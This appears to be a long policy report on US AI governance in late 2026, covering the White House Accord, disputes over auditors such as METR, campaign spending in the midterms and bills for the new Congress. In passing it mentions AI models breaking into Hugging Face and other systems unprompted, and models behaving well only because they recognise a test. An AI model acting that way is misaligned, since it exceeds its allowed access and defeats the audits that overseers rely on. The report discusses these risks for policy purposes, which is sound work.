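Trump and Amodei had never met one-on-one before the dinner on 27 September. According to Axios, Trump invited Amodei personally after a scheduling conflict kept him from a state dinner the previous week. An appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic two days before the dinner, and Amodei's opponents had just sent the White House a new brief accusing him of "a long record of attacking Trump", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Let's go and let's win*. A few hours before the dinner, Trump said that he planned to bring up Amodei's call for slower AI progress and that his own view was "Let's go and let's win."

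In mid-September Trump had written that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Two days after the dinner he told reporters that "Dario has been fantastic" and that Amodei "agrees with everyone". Amodei was also conciliatory, repeating Trump's line that whoever wins AI wins, but he added that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion", Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. When a CNN reporter tried to ask whether the new accord was enough, Trump cut her off and called her network fake news.

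Amodei regained access within days of the attacks, without publicly withdrawing his call for a slowdown. This is some evidence that blunt public statements don't always end a relationship with this White House, where so much depends on the president's opinion of a person. But few advocates could do the same, because Amodei ran one of the world's leading AI companies and Trump wanted its cooperation. Trump would probably not have had dinner with the director of a small nonprofit whom officials had called a cultist.

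The friendlier tone also did little to resolve Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was still calling the company a supply-chain risk in November. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the dinner had gone well but expected relations to "flip at least five times in the next twelve months".

### What the companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is 308 words long. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and on the day of the signing he ordered federal agencies to use his preferred term wherever the law allowed. The signatories were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the White House lunch but do not appear to have signed.

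They agreed that every company developing the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

1. It should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems unprompted.
2. An internal team should make sure that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
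3. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards and agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The accord is not legally enforceable. It sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits, as PYMNTS noted in *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. A company could therefore keep an alarming audit private. Asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding, yeah." Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, according to CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

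### Small progress or an empty promise

Mowshowitz called the accord "nonzero Actual Progress rather than a step backwards". He thought a deal was possible because Trump cared mostly about how the terms sounded. Trump disliked words like "pause" and "slow down" but had no particular objection to audits, so executives who cared more about the content could get some of the safeguards they wanted by presenting them as part of winning. Mowshowitz expected the companies to comply, since the steps were basic and no company would want to announce that it had no internal controls.

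He was less sure that compliance would help, because OpenAI already had such a board committee when its models broke into Hugging Face. He thought that either nobody had told the committee what it needed to know or it had failed to act.

Mowshowitz thought the most important part was the promise to hold regular meetings. Amodei had said that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" of competition law before companies could coordinate on safety. Mowshowitz considered the promise close to such a waiver in practice, because the administration was unlikely to prosecute companies for meetings it had endorsed. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83* also suggested that the promise might matter more than the four layers, which went little further than what the leading companies had already committed to.

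This protection is fragile. The accord covers safety standards but does not mention pacing. An informal understanding with the White House lasts only as long as Trump's goodwill, which Mowshowitz himself expected to come and go. The understanding also does not bind the courts, and a lawsuit had already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

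Others saw much less in the accord. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argued that the companies had agreed to less than they had publicly demanded all month, and that every signatory already had the four layers. It suggested they hoped Congress would later write their existing practices into law, which would cost them nothing and burden smaller rivals. That motive fits Anthropic and OpenAI better than Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which had opposed a standards group that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning, and had not endorsed outside audits before the accord.

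Senator Elizabeth Warren called the accord "a recipe for disaster". David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role in OpenAI's safety team, said it was "no substitute for hard law" and gave companies a lot of freedom while new models were arriving within weeks of each other. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) quoted his warning alongside reports from a San Francisco technology week, where founders and investors celebrated the government's hands-off approach. Their reaction supports the suspicion that the accord gave officials a reason to do nothing more.

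There was some evidence against that suspicion. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had not wanted to take up AI safety, said after the lunch that "a little oversight", including transparency and external audits, would be appropriate. The day before the signing, OpenAI had also held back a new model because it failed the company's own safety tests, so at least one company was sometimes willing to restrain itself. But OpenAI made that decision before it signed the accord, which would still leave it free to decide differently next time.

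Despite this, campaigners kept pushing for a slowdown. On 3 October more than 60 popular online creators, including Mark Rober and the makers of the Kurzgesagt science videos, launched Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

### Who should audit the companies

The accord let each company choose its own auditor, an arrangement Musk described as "grading each other's homework". David Sacks said on his podcast that professional auditors, not nongovernmental organisations, should monitor AI. Other Trump allies in the technology industry wanted the largest American consulting firms to do it, according to World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, a Chinese-language summary of a Washington Post report from 6 October.

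Their main target was METR, the nonprofit that had co-written the independent report on the Hugging Face break-in. In September Sacks had written that METR was too close to Anthropic to count as independent, and other critics pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answered that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. METR does not depend on Anthropic for its income, but its staff come from a small community in which many people have worked together, share donors or are friends. Evaluators may find it hard to accuse friends of recklessness, even without a financial tie.

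On 18 September, shortly after Sacks's post, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. Each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Amodei had promised to bring in outside evaluators before the announcement, and a deal of that size is hard to arrange in a few days, so Anthropic may not have been giving in to Sacks, despite the timing. Anthropic also said it was in talks with METR, which would use its own money, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

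Accenture is not obviously more independent. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from a shared pool or from government. Accenture also makes its money by helping businesses and governments use AI. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum standards for evaluators. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. The second condition could rule out many large consulting firms, which are likely to be customers or partners of the companies they would audit.

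Sacks's preference for professionals is easier to defend in principle. Large firms can supply many more people than METR, and they have experience checking whether a company follows its own procedures. But financial auditors work from accounting rules that took decades to develop, and AI has no equivalent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Somebody has to develop those standards, and METR had relevant experience because it had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year.

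### METR gets in anyway

On 15 October Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any of its outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cited the accord's promise of external audits as part of the background. The White House had not specified what kind of organisation should do the audits, so Anthropic could use the accord to justify hiring METR, which Sacks had criticised.

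NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to them publicly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, got more limited access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture's access and publication rights were also more limited than METR's at that stage.

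Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what reviewers published, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic softened its position during the talks over these terms. But Anthropic chose METR and wrote the terms with it, and nothing in the accord would stop the company from ending the arrangement after a critical report. An evaluator chosen by a regulator would have less reason to worry about being dropped for criticizing a company.

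METR also faced pressure from the government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was expected to examine it as part of a wider investigation of AI companies, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. The FTC had an ordinary reason to do so, since METR knew a lot about the summer's incidents. But FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already called the companies' safety campaign a strategy for locking out competitors. Answering an official inquiry is also a much heavier burden for a nonprofit than for OpenAI.

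### The Super Intelligence Force

Ferguson soon had a second role. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and keep America in the lead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would head it. Ferguson would help lead it, along with Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also take part, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Sacks was a member but not one of the leaders.

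In September Michael had compared warnings of extinction to a death cult's philosophy. None of the members named in these reports came from a safety nonprofit. Trump said the force would consult public interest groups but did not say which.

Yet the force began with work that safety advocates had wanted. At its first meeting it commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked Michael to set up ways of reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The report's scope went considerably further than Trump's June order, which had dealt only with hacking.

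Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told The Washington Post that Trump's allies were trying to smear anyone who pushed for meaningful regulation. But he also said that advocates had already won the argument in Washington and in the wider culture, and that the public was on their side. An AP-NORC poll from around then supports his claim about the public. In it, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. His claim about Washington was premature, because Congress had not passed any of the summer's safety bills. Public concern also gives officials a reason to promise audits, but not much reason to care whether METR or Accenture does them.

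### Ideas without the people behind them

Outside audits were central to the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, when few people in Congress had heard of the idea. Two years later Trump endorsed a voluntary version, even though the idea's early advocates had lost favour in Washington and his officials were mocking the movement many of them came from. The companies under scrutiny signed the accord themselves, and it lacked the legal duties and the power to block a release that had made up much of the bill.

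The exclusion matters more for audits than for a rule that companies must report a break-in within three days, which would work about equally well whoever proposed it. An audit depends much more on the auditor, who has to notice, for example, when a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test. Anthropic says evaluators need to understand such failures. Many of the people who do work for AI companies or for the nonprofits that Sacks wanted to keep out, so auditors from outside both groups could follow every step of the accord and still miss the danger the audit was meant to find.

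Government testers could provide some of that expertise without depending on the companies, but they were in a weak position. By early November CAISI, which officials had renamed again to include "Super Intelligence", had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some people hoped this would bring the centre more money and influence, while others feared officials would suppress findings the industry disliked.

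The White House also said that Trump had asked the council of science and technology advisers, which Sacks co-chairs, for a report on AI risks. This was apparently the report that the Super Intelligence Force had commissioned.

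## Campaign money, the midterms and plans for the new Congress, to December 2026

The White House Accord left any binding rules to Congress, and rival donors had been spending for a year to influence who would win seats there. The two largest networks, one favoring light federal rules for AI and the other strict ones, together put at least $117 million into the 2026 elections, about four times what Bankman-Fried's PAC had raised in 2022. Democrats then won both chambers easily, and people in the AI safety community began arguing about how to use a friendlier Congress while Trump could still veto its bills.

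### Leading the Future and its opponents

Leading the Future started in August 2025 as a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency PAC that had built up an enormous fund and used it to oppose candidates who favoured regulation and help friendly ones in both parties. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, published by HR NEWS, Think Big backed Democrats, American Mission backed Republicans, and the nonprofit Build American AI could run advertisements about issues without naming its donors.

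The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, although its main committee's federal filing listed $50.3 million raised directly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each.

Public First opened a few months later to oppose it. Two former members of Congress lead Public First: Brad Carson, the Democrat who co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Dario Amodei gave $1 million and Anthropic gave $40 million to the group's nonprofit arm (McHugh, *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not allow its money to be spent on elections. The condition probably had a limited effect, because a group that gets money for lobbying can save its other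 donations for campaigns.

A smaller group on the left joined in June 2026. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) described it as a $5 million super PAC of technology workers and unions. In October, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that a group called Guardrails Action had threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" if they would not commit to safety regulation.

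### The race over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was a Democratic House primary in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had written New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future named him its main target in November 2025. Bores wrote in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that Leading the Future's founders wanted to "make an example" of him so that no other politician would try to regulate AI.

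An EA Forum appeal, *consider supporting alex bores*, accepted that reading and asked members to help. It warned that if the industry crushed Bores, future politicians would be less willing to stand up to AI companies. It also complained that the attack advertisements never mentioned AI safety because the industry's position on it was so unpopular. They instead criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, although a Palantir co-founder was among Leading the Future's donors.

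Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Sledge, using federal filings, put the networks' total for the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. As with Carrick Flynn in Oregon in 2022, outside groups spent much more for him than against him, so the industry's spending alone can't explain his defeat.

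The loss didn't silence other candidates, which the EA Forum appeal had warned might happen. Dozens of Democrats campaigned against the technology industry that autumn and won. OpenAI's employees were so angry about the race that Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation. The investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again.

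### What the spending achieved

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom at least 41 won. Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and won 10 of 17 races. These records don't show that the industry's money worked better, because Leading the Future gave mostly to candidates in safe seats, who were likely to win anyway.

Leading the Future did badly where it took risks. It and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reported that Republican House candidates in North Carolina and Montana, who each received more than $500,000, also lost. But Republicans were losing all over the country, so these defeats are weak evidence that voters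 punished candidates for taking AI money.

Several Republicans backed by Public First also lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The winners it backed matter more to the safety community. They include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, both of whom won House seats. Public First also helped Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, survive a primary challenge from the left. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, who lost to a challenger the group supported.

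By late October the two big networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future said money was better spent on primaries, when candidates need name recognition and are still forming their views. Observers who spoke to Sledge thought the network had realised how much the public disliked AI. A watchdog group alleged that Leading the Future broke disclosure rules by moving more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations.

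Money spent on safe seats can still buy access, which is more useful for stopping a law than for passing one, because a bill has to get through several stages and opponents can block it at any of them. But Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders opposed, even after the network had spent over $2 million on advertisements for him.

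### The coming flood of laboratory wealth

Anthropic's flotation in November made many of its employees rich, and some of them want to spend their money on AI safety. Anton Leicht's *The Flood* had argued during the summer that this money could help presidential candidates learn to talk about AI safety before 2028, and could encourage a divided Congress to act. But the money could also discredit the cause if it arrived too visibly through too few organisations. Opponents would have an obvious target, and candidates might avoid the subject altogether, as some already had because of the industry's spending.

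Leicht thought only a few groups in Washington could handle large political donations, and that most of them shared one strategy. His example was the draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. It would have turned the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and given CAISI more money and authority. In return, the industry would have got a three-year ban on many state AI laws.

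ARI responded with advertisements attacking Trahan. The advertisements left out what the draft would do for safety and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht, who liked the draft, thought ARI was betting on getting a better deal later and on keeping together the broad coalition that had defeated the state-law moratorium in 2025. Child-safety groups and unions in that coalition would not trade state laws for narrow rules on catastrophic risk.

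Leicht called both bets reasonable and admitted that the draft would probably have failed anyway. He worried about the next legislator who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the coalition on privacy or copyright. That legislator had just watched a colleague propose a compromise and be attacked in advertisements for it. Leicht wanted donors to fund a wider range of groups, so that one organisation's bet would not commit everyone.

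Carson co-founded both ARI and Public First, and McHugh reports that donors, many of them effective altruists, are urging him to run for president. Some advocates say they are "not capital constrained", but Carson has not held a seat in Congress since 2005, and one person who knows his plans called his chances a "keyhole shot". If he ran, the best-funded safety organisations would be closely tied to one Democratic candidate. Voters might not care that his money came from the more cautious part of the industry, since Politico's polling found that Americans don't distinguish much between Anthropic and other AI companies. More of them think Amodei is a Republican than a Democrat.

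### How much AI mattered to the result

Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They flipped nine Republican seats, their biggest midterm gain since 1958, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) attributed the scale of the victory to anger about high prices, the Iran war and corruption. Three of the 435 House races were still undecided in late November.

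Polls suggest that data centres mattered to many voters, but that few voted mainly because of AI. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that only 1% named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of all the options (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Both results can be right, because a voter can consider several issues major but rank only one first.

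Local votes are better evidence of how people felt about data centres. Opponents of building them won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters also distrusted politicians who changed their minds late. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development". He then announced a halt to data-centre permits, but still lost.

People voted on electricity bills, noise, jobs and powerful companies, so none of this evidence measures concern about losing control of AI. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Mills that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing but felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". Still, when Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug makers. New members therefore have a good reason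 to act on AI, but not necessarily in the way the safety community wants.

### The 80,000 Hours plan for Congress

After the election, Rob Wiblin set out a plan for the new Congress on the 80,000 Hours podcast, which he hosts. He said the Congress's two-year term might be the most important two years for AI that there will ever be. He thought AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash against Republicans, but the published polls don't establish that ranking.

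The plan starts from the number of votes a law needs. Sixty senators can end a filibuster, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat agreed, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Trump said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*. Afterwards he told The New York Times that he was open to good ideas, but that Democrats "have to come to us".

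Wiblin thought 60 Senate votes were probably achievable but a veto override was not, at least for rules strong enough to be useful. He suggested four things Congress could do immediately.

The first was to pass measures that both parties already like. He thought some of them might win 70 to 90 Senate votes. Congress could require AI companies to stop China from stealing their models, tighten export controls and pursue chip smugglers. It might also agree to protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents to Congress, and require shutdown mechanisms.

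Congress could also add AI provisions, such as funding for CAISI, to bills it has to pass. Senators could question Trump's nominees about AI and reject unsuitable ones, and committees could make company staff testify under oath. Wiblin wanted the committees to ask how much computing power the companies were using for new models, and whether any safety tests had produced results too embarrassing to publish.

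He did not expect this to be enough. He thought AI companies might fully automate their research as soon as 2027, and he wanted a slowdown while models were near human level so that developers would have time to check them. He guessed that it would take another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation to persuade Trump or produce a veto-proof majority. He therefore thought people should draft good laws now and be ready to work 100-hour weeks when the shock came. Until then, he hoped California would act.

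### Does the plan hold up?

The vote counts are sound, but Wiblin may be too optimistic about finding 60 senators. He names three sympathetic Republicans, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn, and guesses that many more quietly agree. However, senators who want action on AI may disagree about what to do. Blackburn led the final move against the moratorium in 2025, but her own AI bill would preempt state laws.

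Members of Congress who agree on an aim may also disagree once a bill says how to achieve it. Hardly any of them want China to steal American models, but Wiblin's proposal would make companies fix their security before training more powerful models, which could stop AI development for months. Republicans who support the aim might well vote against that.

The annual defence authorisation, a must-pass bill, sets policy but doesn't itself supply money, so CAISI would normally get its funding through a separate appropriations bill. The government shuts down when appropriations bills fail to pass, not when the defence authorisation does. Trump doesn't always sign must-pass bills. He vetoed the defence authorisation in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. His allies can use these bills too, and in 2025 they tried to attach preemption to the defence bill.

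Wiblin underrates the Senate's power over nominees. Rejecting one takes only 51 votes, so Democrats could do it without any Republicans, although Trump could often leave an acting official in place. Democrats could also hold hearings without help from Trump or his party, and they were already eager to. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that Democrats would have to plant new forests for all the subpoenas. A hearing can't slow down an AI company, but it could reveal facts that make a later law easier to pass.

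The summer's events support the advice to prepare for a shock, which resembles Green-Lowe's case for having a bill ready. But politicians may draw the wrong lesson from a shock, as when Mythos led them to think mainly about hacking. Wiblin himself expects the public to be angry and most legislators to know little, and he thinks the slogan will be "ban superintelligence". Under those conditions, Congress might pass a law that punishes AI companies without making AI safer.

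### Should the cause take a side?

Almost any law will need Republican votes, and people in the community disagree about how to win them. The traditional advice was to stay out of party politics. If voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, a Republican senator who supports it risks a primary challenge, and the next Republican president has a reason to repeal whatever Democrats pass. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht also feared that campaigners would make the public's genuine support for safety rules look manufactured.

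Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, and his wife Randan, another conservative campaigner, have been recruiting Republicans, parents and religious leaders. Shapira interviewed them in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* and doubted that modest bills and data-centre protests would lead to action in time. They replied that the bills and protests build the coalition needed to regulate superintelligence.

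The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026) that the community worries too much about partisan allies. He thinks taking up a popular position makes a politician look better without making the position look worse. Trump retreated on tariffs and on what Lovely calls the occupation of Minneapolis under fierce partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders opposed Flock surveillance cameras, many right-wingers said they disliked him but agreed with him.

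Lovely would also welcome more money for right-wing groups. He mainly argues that Trump may be the only person who can stop frontier AI development, and that Trump is unlikely to do something he thinks would hurt the stock market unless the issue becomes much bigger. Most of the people who could make it bigger have partisan audiences.

His examples show that partisan criticism can make a president drop an unpopular policy. None of them shows Republicans voting for a law that Democrats had adopted as a party cause, which a bill in the new Congress would require. Climate policy is a difficult case for his argument, because many climate measures are popular and most Republican politicians still oppose them. Trump has already compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change.

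The manager of Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, now an adviser to Guardrails Alliance, argued in *I was Zohran’s campaign manager* (2026) that AI regulation is the same fight against corporate power that unions and the populist left have always fought. The post said neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would be an ally when it mattered, because any rule that greatly reduced the risk of extinction would also reduce their profits. It also said Anthropic's reputation as the good AI company might be "a hollow branding exercise".

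This warning is fair now that Anthropic has shareholders to please, and it is awkward for Public First. But a law that costs AI companies money doesn't necessarily make AI safer. A tax on data centres could cut profits without affecting the most dangerous research. Treating the companies as enemies would also make it harder to use their employees' warnings, which did more for the cause that summer than any campaign.

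Guardrails Alliance is already acting on the populist theory. After the election it sent every Democratic office in Congress a memo recommending a message about "AI oligarchs" who are out of step with the public. Its founder, Shaunna Thomas, told Holzman in *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers* that the group had tested its messages on voters from both parties. Evidence that Republican voters like a message is useful, but it doesn't show that Republican senators can safely vote with the Democrats who use it.

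Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, sponsored a bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Each side can cite his case, because defying Trump on AI ended the bill even with a Republican sponsor but did not end Fiefia's career. Nobody has shown how many people voted on that issue.

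A pollster could get better evidence by describing the same bill to Republican voters as Sanders's, as Hawley's or with no sponsor named, and comparing their answers. If Sanders's name made little difference, Lovely would have a stronger case. Votes in Congress would be more informative, because the older argument is mainly about politicians. Republican sponsors might abandon bills in 2027 as Democrats campaign on them, and those who stay might face primary challenges; either would be evidence for that argument. Anthropic's lobbying on a bill that would actually slow it down would test the populist claim about the companies.

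### The bills and who supports them

All the current bills lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The bills range from rules that most large developers already partly follow to a ban on the companies' central goal.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Support in the safety community |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require risk disclosure, audits and incident reports; limit state laws on the same subjects | Leicht liked the earlier draft; ARI campaigned against it |
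| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require developers to be able to shut models down; allow emergency shutdown orders | AI Policy Network and other safety groups; ControlAI's Leahy called it a great step |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Require federal testing of advanced AI | PauseAI US lobbied for it |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Blackburn (R) | Override state AI laws, among other measures | Ethan Elasky, a safety researcher, considers it a bill against AI safety |
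| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced development and create a federal agency | Closest to what MIRI and PauseAI want |

The groups most hopeful about insider work tend to favour the testing and reporting bills. People who want a halt see these bills as a start at best, though PauseAI US has lobbied for both the bills and a halt.

Democrats and Republicans have continued to cooperate since the election. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caucus plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised.

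### Preemption after the election

By the end of November, Congress had still not passed the law against state AI rules that the industry wanted. The administration had tried to get the same result in other ways. Besides Trump's 2025 order, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July arguing that existing federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. No court tested the administration's broader legal theory against Colorado's law, because the state replaced it in May, before any ruling on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC thought the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

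Successive proposals in Congress would leave states more power to regulate AI. The June draft would have blocked many state laws for three years, and 203 state legislators signed a letter against it. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would stop states only from adding developer duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law that protects people better than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan also wanted new disclosure and audit rules for AI that helps to build better AI.

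ARI's decision to wait for a better deal therefore looks good so far. But Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, had not accepted the changes by 1 December, and Trahan might go ahead without him. A floor also gives the companies much less reason to support the bill, because they would still face different rules in different states. Trahan may end up with a stronger text but fewer of the Republican votes needed to pass it.

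The session between the election and January also tested Wiblin's advice about must-pass bills. After a scandal over Nvidia and a customer suspected of helping China get restricted chips, members of both parties tried to add export controls to the annual defence bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding some, but negotiators were still revising the wording at the start of December.

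Debate over preemption continued at a Washington panel on 1 December, where Fiefia said that states should keep control of matters such as children's online safety and fraud while Congress dealt with catastrophic risks. He said of a three-year freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The head of the technology trade group CCIA replied that companies need one national standard and that conflicting rules hurt small firms most.

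### The Bay Area's absence from Washington

Much of the text was unsettled, so people who understand the technology could still change it. Ethan Elasky complained in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (2026) that most of them don't try. At a conference in Washington, he had noticed that he and many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area treated Congress as beyond their control. When they discussed competition between AI companies, somebody would say that more regulation was needed, and the discussion would stop there.

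His main example was a proposal for the government to license independent organisations to evaluate AI models. People involved in writing a bill told him about possible conditions for a licence. Evaluators might have to be for-profit companies, wait for some period before hiring anyone who had left a leading AI company, or refuse money from funders with ties to such a company. The last condition could exclude any group that Coefficient Giving supports, because Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

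Elasky thought such rules could shut out specialist groups such as METR, Apollo and Transluce. He argued that even a voluntary licence could do harm, because a company could choose a weaker evaluator and point to the government's approval if something went wrong. He was repeating private conversations and had no draft he could publish, so others cannot check how serious the proposals were.

The conditions on hiring and funding respond to doubts about METR's independence, and waiting periods are common in other fields. But these conditions could also exclude many of the people best able to spot a deceptive model. The for-profit rule is much harder to defend, because a business that wants repeat customers has more reason to please them than a charity does. A researcher could explain this to a congressional staffer in one page.

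Elasky estimated that reading a bill, writing a memo of no more than three pages and talking to the staffer who handles AI for one's own representative would take several hours. He said the offices working on these bills particularly wanted to hear from current and former employees of AI companies. He advised people who are bad at talking to anyone outside the technology world to do something else.
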